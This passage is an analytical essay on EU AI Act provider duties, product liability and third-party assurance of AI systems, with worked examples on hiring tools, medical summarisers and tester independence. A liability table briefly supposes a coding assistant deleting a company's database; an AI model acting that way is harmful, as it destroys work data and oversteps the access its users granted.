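This monitoring depends on deployers sending back useful data, and some failures arise from interactions between different providers' systems. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to warn ward staff. An update from its provider makes the risk system more accurate for elderly patients. But the warning system's provider tested it with scores from the old version, so it may now miss patients who are getting worse. Each system could pass its own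 assessment while the two together become less safe. The paper is part of a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though it states that the views are the author's own.

### A worked example: screening job applicants

Suppose a software company licenses a general-purpose chatbot and turns it into a tool for screening job applicants. The company gives the chatbot instructions, a job description and a batch of CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. In Schnurr's analysis of a similar case, this is enough to make the company the provider of a high-risk system, even though it doesn't train a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, whether or not they change the technology.

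The company states that the tool is for ranking applicants for warehouse jobs in Germany. It then tests the whole tool on 1,000 past applications, which two experienced recruiters have judged separately.

| | Suitable | Not suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted | 150 | 100 |
| Not shortlisted | 50 | 700 |

Accuracy = (150 + 700) / 1,000 = 85%

Sensitivity = 150 / 200 = 75%

A buyer would learn more from the sensitivity than from the better-looking 85%, because the sensitivity shows that the tool rejects a quarter of suitable applicants. The Act lets the company choose which measure to declare, as long as it can defend the choice as appropriate.

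Suppose the 200 suitable applicants were 120 men and 80 women, and the tool shortlisted 96 of the men (80%) and 54 of the women (68%). If the tool treated men and women alike, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in 20. The company should test the tool on more applications before selling it, and look for a cause, such as a lower ranking for people who have taken career breaks.

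The company then assesses its own tool and sells it to a retailer. The retailer monitors the tool but meets only the applicants on the shortlist. To find out which applicants the tool wrongly rejects, the retailer would have to interview a random sample of those not shortlisted. The Act does not specifically require this, so the company would have to ask for it in the tool's instructions.

Later, the retailer starts using the tool to choose staff for promotion. It adds attendance records and a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Schnurr considers a change like this likely to be a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that alters the tool's purpose or affects its compliance with the Act. The retailer becomes the provider of the modified tool and has to test and assess it again.

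| Event | Who is responsible | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the general-purpose model | Model maker | Document its own tests of the model and explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it |
| Creation of the screening tool | Software company | Test the whole tool for its stated purpose, declare its accuracy and assess conformity |
| Use of the tool | Retailer | Follow the instructions, oversee and monitor the tool, and report problems |
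| Period after the sale | Software company | Collect and analyse data on performance, and correct faults |
| Use for promotions, with new data and video | Retailer, now a provider | Test and assess the tool for its new purpose |

Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist through a setting the company provides. The software company might switch to a newer model, which could greatly change the accuracy. Schnurr argues that the classification depends partly on what the first assessment covered. A provider that plans for a wide range of changes can avoid repeating the assessment, but it has to test more at the start.

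### Models with no stated purpose

A general-purpose model can write poems, fix software and rank applicants, and its maker may not name any of these as its purpose. Schnurr points out that systems built directly on such models generally have no initial assessment to compare later changes with. The rule about changing a system's purpose works for the software company, which clearly set out to make a screening tool. It works less well if a company gives all its staff a general assistant and someone in the personnel department starts using it to summarise and compare CVs. If that counts as a change of purpose, many employers will become providers without knowing it, but if it doesn't, an untested system may influence who gets a job.

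AI agents make this harder still. The rule is written for cases where someone changes the purpose, but an agent with access to a company's files might start ranking applicants as one step in a larger task without anyone having chosen it for that. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with agents have intensified the debate over who is responsible when an agent causes harm.

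The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would put more of the responsibility on the makers of general-purpose systems. Under the draft, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

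A provider can avoid this by clearly excluding high-risk uses everywhere, but this also frees it from having to help companies that ignore the exclusion. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must normally help a company that turns its system into a high-risk one by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. It owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody is to make its system high-risk. A company that builds a screening tool anyway will have all the provider's duties and no right to this help. Article 25 also requires a written agreement on information and access between the company and whoever supplies its model. That requirement has no such exception, but a supplier that has banned the use is unlikely to sign an agreement.

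The Act sets separate rules for the model underneath the system. Its maker must give companies that build on it the information listed in Annex XII, which EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, describes as technical documentation. The makers of the most capable models must also test them for large-scale risks, but not for how well they rank warehouse applicants. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes Commission guidance from July 2025 under which a company that retrains a model can become its legal provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) gives the threshold as a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few companies will come close to that by training a model on CVs, but even a small amount of training can change how it ranks applicants, and the threshold does not measure that effect.

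### Whether the duty belongs upstream or downstream

One argument for shifting more of the testing duty to the model's maker is that it would reduce duplicated work. Suppose 1,000 companies build hiring tools on the same model and each spends 40 hours checking whether it ranks identical CVs lower when the applicant has a foreign-sounding name. That takes 40,000 hours in total, and the maker could do most of the work once. The maker also knows more about the training data, can correct the model and decides when to update it, whereas a small software company may notice an update only when its shortlists change.

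The case for a downstream duty is that a model has no error rate for hiring until someone chooses the job, writes the instructions and sets the cut-off. The maker also doesn't know who will apply. If it had to test every high-risk use that customers might think of, it would probably ban most of those uses, and some customers would ignore the ban. Small developers might not be able to afford the tests.

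These arguments support different tests. A maker can check for faults that would affect many hiring tools, and the company that builds a tool can check how it treats the applicants it is meant for. The Act divides the work roughly this way, but it gives the company building the tool much more to do. The exception in Article 25 also lets the maker withhold what that company needs. The exception would be easier to defend if it applied only to makers that enforce their bans. A maker that forbids hiring tools but knowingly sells to recruitment companies should have to help them test.

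### New dates and late standards

The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those rules were due to apply.

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
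| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Most systems on the market before these dates do not have to comply unless their design changes significantly. According to the amendments, a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit before the relevant date can keep selling the same design. A screening tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years, which gives its provider a reason not to improve it. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

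In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council said the original dates were no longer workable because the technical standards and guidance were late and setting up national authorities had been delayed. European standards bodies write these harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU has officially published one, a company that follows it can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish a template for providers' monitoring plans, only three months before the first rules apply.

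Until a standard covers accuracy, a provider has to decide for itself what "appropriate" means, and the authorities may disagree. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines how hard it is to turn the legal terms in Article 15 into properties that machine-learning researchers can measure. A standard will probably help more with measuring accuracy than with deciding how much is enough, because a miss rate that is suitable for a hiring tool may be far too high for a medical alarm.

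### The Product Liability Directive

Unlike the AI Act's testing rules, the EU's new Product Liability Directive provides for compensation, and it takes effect sooner. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The directive replaces one from 1985.

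The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or on the vendor's computers. This settles a question that US warranty law leaves open for online services. Claimants don't need a contract with the manufacturer or proof that it was careless. If a faulty component caused the damage, they can seek compensation from the makers of both the component and the finished product. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can also be liable as a manufacturer.

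The directive excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is responsible for the software's defects. The directive also excludes information itself, such as the contents of an e-book. This could cause disputes about chatbots, which are software but may cause harm through the information they give users.

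### Poor performance is not the same as a defect

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive states that courts should not judge defectiveness by a product's "fitness for use". A screening tool that ranks applicants at random is useless, but it isn't unsafe in this sense. A translation app that produces clumsy sentences isn't defective either, though one that doubles the dose on a medicine label might be.

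The two questions overlap when a product's purpose is to keep people safe. The directive gives the example of a smoke alarm, whose failure to fulfil its purpose counts in deciding whether it is defective. The same reasoning could apply to a sepsis alarm or a weapons scanner. But one missed patient would not prove a defect, because no alarm catches every case. A court would have to decide how many misses the public should expect, given the alarm's purpose, its foreseeable use and how the manufacturer presented it. A manufacturer that advertised 80% sensitivity and delivered 33% would be in a weaker position than one that had advertised 33%.

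Warnings alone do not make an unsafe product safe. An older product is not defective just because a better one exists, so the improvement in the second version of Epic's sepsis alarm would not by itself have been grounds for a claim over the first.

### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, which is hard if the manufacturer has all the test results. Once the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the manufacturer to compile the evidence it has into understandable documents, while protecting trade secrets. The court presumably can't obtain results from a test that the manufacturer never ran.

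The directive also tells courts to presume some facts unless the manufacturer shows otherwise:

- The product is defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the required evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it malfunctions in an obvious way, like a glass bottle that explodes in normal use.
- The defect caused the damage if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
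- The product is defective, or the defect caused the damage, or both, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the point in question is likely.

The last presumption matters most for AI, because a patient can't be expected to explain how a model arrived at a score. But the patient still needs some evidence. A manufacturer could argue that a missed sepsis alarm made no difference because doctors treated the patient in time anyway, as often happened in the Michigan test of Epic's alarm.

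The presumption about safety rules gives providers another reason to do the AI Act's tests properly, since skipping them could help a claimant. But the Act's requirements don't apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028, so claimants in those cases will have to rely on other safety rules until then.

### Which losses count

Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property the owner uses only for work, and the loss or corruption of data, except data that anyone uses even partly for work. Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not create liability under it.

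| Failure | Main loss | Possible claim under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Screening tool rejects a suitable applicant | Wages, perhaps because of discrimination | No |
| City's chatbot gives an employer wrong advice about tips | Money | No |
| Coding assistant deletes a company's database | Data used for work | No |
| Storage app destroys a family's private files | Personal data | Yes, for the cost of recovering them, if the app is defective |
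| Sepsis alarm misses a patient | Injury or death | Yes, if the alarm is defective and that caused the harm |
| Weapons scanner misses a knife | Injury | Yes, on the same conditions |

A claim that fails under the directive may still succeed under other laws, such as national rules on contracts, negligence or discrimination. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make some fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026 Brando Benifei, a centre-left member of the European Parliament, argued for a renewed European approach in an interview with Jahangir. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back. For now, an applicant wrongly rejected by a screening tool may first have to discover the mistake, and then has to seek a remedy under national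 law.

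## Independent testers: who pays them, what they see and what they can certify

The EU's AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own products. An independent tester, meaning a person or organisation that neither built nor runs the system, has less reason to overlook its faults. But many independent testers work for the companies whose systems they test. Partnership on AI's *Closing the Assurance Divide* (2026) describes external assurance, in which outsiders assess whether an AI system deserves trust and report the result, as the work of professionals under contract. The contract can determine what the tester sees, what counts as a good result and who reads the report.

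### Singapore's pilot and sandbox

The AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), began arranging outside tests in February 2025. Its report, *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025), describes how 17 organisations with applications built on language models worked with 16 specialist testing firms. Some organisations found their own tester, and the foundation matched the others. Each application had to be in use or intended for use, and the tester had to examine the whole application rather than just the model.

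Twelve of the 17 applications were for staff and five were for the public. The applications included a tool that drafts a bank's emails to wealthy clients, a tool that screens job candidates and a chatbot for Changi Airport. Accuracy was the main concern. Standard benchmarks could not measure it because they contain no questions about one bank's rules or one hospital's records. Most testers therefore wrote questions for the application or simulated unusual users.

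Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or creating realistic test data. In five cases, confidentiality, privacy or security rules made this harder. Most testers used only a few hundred test cases, and many of the tests took the two sides a combined 50 to 100 hours.

In July 2025 the pilot became a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Deployers meet testing firms and choose one "based on commercial discussions", according to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*. They then have three months to finish the tests and write a case study. AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 30 case studies, 17 from the pilot and 13 from the sandbox.

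### A hospital's report summariser

Changi General Hospital, a public hospital in Singapore, built one of the pilot's applications to summarise colonoscopy reports. Doctors use colonoscopies to find and remove polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so patients who have had them need another colonoscopy some years later. The application reads the colonoscopy report and the lab report on the tissue, extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of the polyps, and uses US guidelines to recommend when the patient should return. The hospital hoped to use it widely without a person checking every summary.

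AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how SoftServe, a consulting firm, tested a hospital's application for summarising medical reports. The hospital had been using an off-the-shelf tool to score the quality of each summary, but was unsure whether the scores were reliable. Hospital staff and medical experts wrote down the correct facts and recommendation for about 100 anonymised old cases, and the hospital changed the application's instructions so that it listed the eight facts in a fixed format. SoftServe then checked the facts and the recommendation separately. SoftServe also wrote the guidelines as a computer program to check whether each recommendation followed from the facts, and looked for contradictions, such as a size for the largest adenoma in a patient with no adenomas.

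Some recommendations were right even though a fact was wrong, because different facts can lead to the same advice. For example, the US guidelines recommend a three-year interval before the next colonoscopy after five to ten small adenomas, and also after any adenoma of 10 mm or more. After only one or two small ones, the interval is seven to ten years. If the application miscounts the small adenomas of a patient who also has a large one, it can still recommend the right interval. The same mistake could lead to the wrong interval for a patient who has only one or two small adenomas.

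| Patient's adenomas | Application's count | Its recommendation | Correct recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six, the largest 12 mm | Two, the largest 12 mm | 3 years | 3 years |
| Six, the largest 6 mm | Two, the largest 6 mm | 7 to 10 years | 3 years |

A test that checked only recommendations would pass the application on the first patient and miss the fault that endangers the second.

The case study doesn't give the scores, which are confidential. Even a published score would need careful reading. If the application got each fact right 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, the share of summaries with all eight facts right would be:

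0.95⁸ ≈ 66%

A hospital could then truthfully describe the application as 95% accurate even though a third of its summaries contained a mistake. The sample was also small. By the calculation used for New York's chatbot, even 100 perfect summaries would be consistent with an error rate of up to 3%. The case study suggests that a future test might need 1,000 examples. It also reports that SoftServe's program lacked rules for some unusual cases, so both the test and the application needed checking.

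The whole exercise took about 30 hours, which is not long for a method that a hospital can run again after each change. However, a larger test would take more time from the busy experts who supply the correct answers.

### A published failure

The medical school at Nanyang Technological University published more of its tester's findings. Its voice chatbot plays a patient so that students can practise showing empathy, gathering information and setting priorities. In AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)*, the testing firm Knovel Engineering describes asking the chatbot 29 clinical questions in warm, neutral and curt tones of voice. The tone did not change how the simulated patient behaved.

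The case study calls this a limitation in realism, but it is more serious because empathy is part of the chatbot's stated purpose. A student who shouts at the patient gets much the same response as one who is kind, and may learn that tone doesn't matter. A test of the patient's medical facts would not have found the problem. Knovel also found that updates after the first round of tests had made the chatbot less stable when handling English and Chinese, which is a good reason to repeat the full test after each repair.

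### Plans to make outside testing normal

The UK government's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, published in September 2025, focuses on the testers themselves. It proposes a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills testers need, as steps towards professional certification. The government considers it more practical to start by certifying individuals than their methods, because standards for testing AI are still immature. According to the OECD's *AI Assurance Innovation Fund*, the government will also spend £11 million on new assurance methods, especially for highly capable systems.

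The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a US nonprofit that promotes outside audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. It proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles the short, limited-access tests that these companies already commission, and the highest would be reliable enough to support a treaty between countries that distrust each other. The audits would cover safety and security. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI's safety team follows its procedures, but would not learn whether a hospital's application counts polyps correctly or whether people who use ChatGPT make better medical decisions.

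In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University present an assessment procedure that could be used on ordinary products. They argue that an outside assessment should examine both how an organisation built a system and what results the system produces. It should also cover every stage and everyone involved, give testers clear instructions, recommend specific improvements and be supported by evidence that it works. Their prototype consists of a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for each role, a grid for grading each stage from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and a report template.

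They tried it on a company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, interviewing 11 people in all. The company had built its tool partly because managers wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the project was feasible. A designer described "building something that no one was asking for". An accuracy test can't detect that kind of failure, but interviews before development might have prevented it.

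The researchers collected no data on how either system performed, so they tried only the part of the method that examines how the systems were built. They also did not speak to anyone who had applied for housing. Six outside experts, recruited through professional contacts, mostly thought the method was sound and usable, but they had seen only a ten-minute presentation of it.

### When the tested company pays

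A tester that depends on its client for future work has a reason to report favorable results. In the stadium test of Evolv's weapons scanner, the company paid the testers, drafted the scoring criteria and edited the report. One case doesn't show that payment usually distorts results, but an experiment in another field provides stronger evidence.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories must hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the auditors' readings with independent measurements. Under the usual system, in which each factory chose and paid its auditor, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the true share was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

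For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from paying auditors from the common fund.

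Testers of AI systems in Singapore are probably less tempted to report favourable results than pollution auditors in Gujarat were. The deployers in Singapore volunteered, presumably to find faults, and don't need a pass to stay in business, whereas the factories in Gujarat wanted only a reading below the limit. The temptation will grow if customers or regulators start to demand a favourable report before they accept an AI product.

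When test results are secret, outsiders can't discover a testing firm's errors. Secrecy therefore defeats the argument, made by defenders of client-paid testing, that a firm known for leniency would lose its value to clients because nobody would trust its reports. A better defence is that financial auditors also take money from the companies they examine, but AI testing has few of the safeguards that the law imposes on auditors. These include bans on some other work for the same client, inspections by a regulator and, at listed companies, appointment by a committee of directors independent of management.

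The other defence is that nobody else will pay. Demand is weak even when clients can choose their tester. One of the experts whom Kim and colleagues interviewed could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to an outside assessment. The researchers themselves have a tie to a testing firm, PwC. The accounting firm sells AI testing, took part in Singapore's pilot and sponsors a centre that helped fund their work. Free tests don't remove the conflict of interest. AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that a firm that has tested for free may use the sandbox to win paid work.

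IMDA and the foundation are working towards covering part of the testers' fees, but they plan to give the money to the deployer, who would still choose the tester. They could follow Gujarat's example more closely by paying testers directly and assigning each deployer a tester from a list of suitable firms. An assigned firm might know less about the deployer's business, and some deployers would refuse to take part. It would therefore make sense to start with applications that could seriously harm people, such as the colonoscopy tool.

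### How much the tester can see

A tester who can only ask questions and read answers may find that a system fails without finding out why. SoftServe could locate errors in the colonoscopy tool because the hospital had made the tool list its facts. Resaro, another of the pilot's testing firms, gives a similar example in its *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*. It tested a legal research tool that searches a library of cases and then writes an answer. The tool's answers closely matched the cases it retrieved, but it often missed the most relevant ones. A lawyer could therefore get a well-sourced answer that omitted the leading case. Because Resaro could examine the search separately, the tool's engineers knew which part to repair.

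In the pilot, four of the 17 pairs lacked detailed records of what happened inside the application. Confidentiality sometimes limited testers' access to the test data, the instructions given to the model or the application itself. Companies have good reasons to protect patients' records and trade secrets, but they can often do so without denying testers access. In at least two cases, the deployer let the tester work inside a separate copy of its system.

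The tester's report should also state what the tester couldn't see. Kim and colleagues propose four overall ratings, one of which is that the tester lacked adequate access to carry out the evaluation. This rating discourages a company from withholding evidence in the hope of a clean report. Without it, a reader could assume that a system has no faults just because the tester found none.

### What counts as a pass

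Two competent testers can disagree about the same answer because they use the same word differently. Many testers measure "faithfulness", which compares an answer with the documents it should be based on. According to the pilot report, this can mean either that the documents support the answer or only that they don't contradict it. Suppose a museum's chatbot says the museum opens at nine, but its documents don't mention opening hours. The answer fails under the stricter meaning and passes under the looser one. In AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, pilot participants asked for standards that would lead two testers of the same system to the same result.

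Singapore proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, in April 2026. It would cover how organisations test generative AI, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). A common method would make results easier to compare. Like the EU's planned standards, however, it would probably not settle how many errors are acceptable.

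Resaro grades about 15 qualities separately, from A to E, instead of setting a single pass mark. In 2026 it graded 12 qualities of a chatbot that answers questions about crime statistics for the interior ministry of the German state of Baden-Württemberg. These included accuracy and how well the chatbot coped with misspelled questions. The minister used the grades to decide whether to launch it. This division of work is sensible because a testing firm can measure errors but has no authority to decide how many a government should tolerate. The grades still depend on someone choosing where a B becomes a C. Resaro says the chatbot has since performed as expected, but gives no figures.

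### What a certificate covers

A buyer who sees the word "accredited" needs to know whether it describes the tester, the company or the product. In May 2026, the AI Verify Foundation announced a programme to accredit testing firms, and its *News* page reports that it has since approved the first group. The foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* lists what it checks: technical competence, good standing, finances, operations and whether the firm can do the work it advertises. The foundation says accreditation does not guarantee that a system the firm has tested is safe. Accreditation also does not cover changes to the system after the test.

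Checking competence is worthwhile, because even specialists make mistakes. In a guest article in the pilot report, the co-founder of a testing firm writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence. The correct number is about nine times higher:

Chance of catching it in 10,000 prompts = 1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%

Prompts needed for 99.99% confidence = ln(0.0001) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 92,000

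The published criteria do not cover a tester's independence from its clients. The foundation may also have a conflict of interest, since Resaro is one of its leading members and was among the firms interested in accreditation. Accreditation is free, so the foundation at least doesn't earn a fee for each approval.

UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, has approved the standards organisation BSI to certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. That standard covers how a company manages AI, such as how it assigns responsibilities and reviews risks, so a company could meet it and still sell a chatbot that gives wrong answers.

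### Who gets to read the results

The organisers of Singapore's pilot did not ask for its results. The sandbox also keeps test results between the deployer and the tester, and participants can exclude regulators altogether, according to the AI Verify Foundation. Other testers can learn a lot from the published methods, but a patient at Changi General Hospital can't find out how often the colonoscopy tool is wrong. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research*, on a sandbox test of the Singapore Academy of Law's research tool, also explains what the firm measured but doesn't give the scores.

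Secrecy has some benefits. Deployers may be more willing to volunteer and to show testers their weak points if competitors won't see the results, and Evolv's point about helping attackers applies to some other products too. But secrecy also lets a company publish only its best result. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and a tester asks it 100 questions. It has about a 6% chance of scoring 95 or more. If the company commissions five such tests, the chance that at least one reaches 95 rises to about 26%:

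1 − 0.94⁵ ≈ 27% (or 26% before rounding)

A company that wants outsiders to trust its result could register each test before it starts, then publish the system's version, its purpose, the number of questions and the error rate, while withholding details that would help an attacker. Kim and colleagues suggest studying whether regularly publishing assurance reports would pressure companies to improve.

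### Testers whom nobody hired

Journalists and academics can avoid most of these restrictions because they choose what to test and publish what they find. The Markup needed nobody's permission to question New York's chatbot. The University of Michigan's researchers could test Epic's sepsis alarm because their own hospital used it. But neither group could have tested a bank's internal complaints assistant. Unpaid testers also have no duty to repeat their tests, so a system may get one embarrassing result and then go untested for years.

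They can also face legal trouble. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Researchers who wanted to use fake profiles to check hiring websites for discrimination feared that breaking the websites' terms of use would count as unauthorised access. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court held that it would not, and in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court interpreted the law more narrowly than prosecutors had. These decisions greatly reduced the risk of prosecution for using a public website in ways its owner forbids, but companies can still sue for breach of contract or close accounts. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising, saying that their data collection broke its rules.

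Copyright law creates another risk for researchers who have to get around technical protections, such as a block on automated access. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research into AI bias and other harmful outputs, partly because it thought much of the difficulty came from other sources, such as companies' terms of use.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend the accounts of researchers who test their systems in good faith and disclose problems responsibly. Independent reviewers could help decide who qualifies, because a company deciding alone could protect only the researchers it likes. The main objection is that people with bad intentions might pose as researchers, but the promise would cover only those who follow rules against causing harm.

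The proposal is less useful for products that other companies build on these models. A promise from OpenAI would not stop a software company from suing a journalist who tested its hiring tool, or require an employer to let the journalist use the tool.
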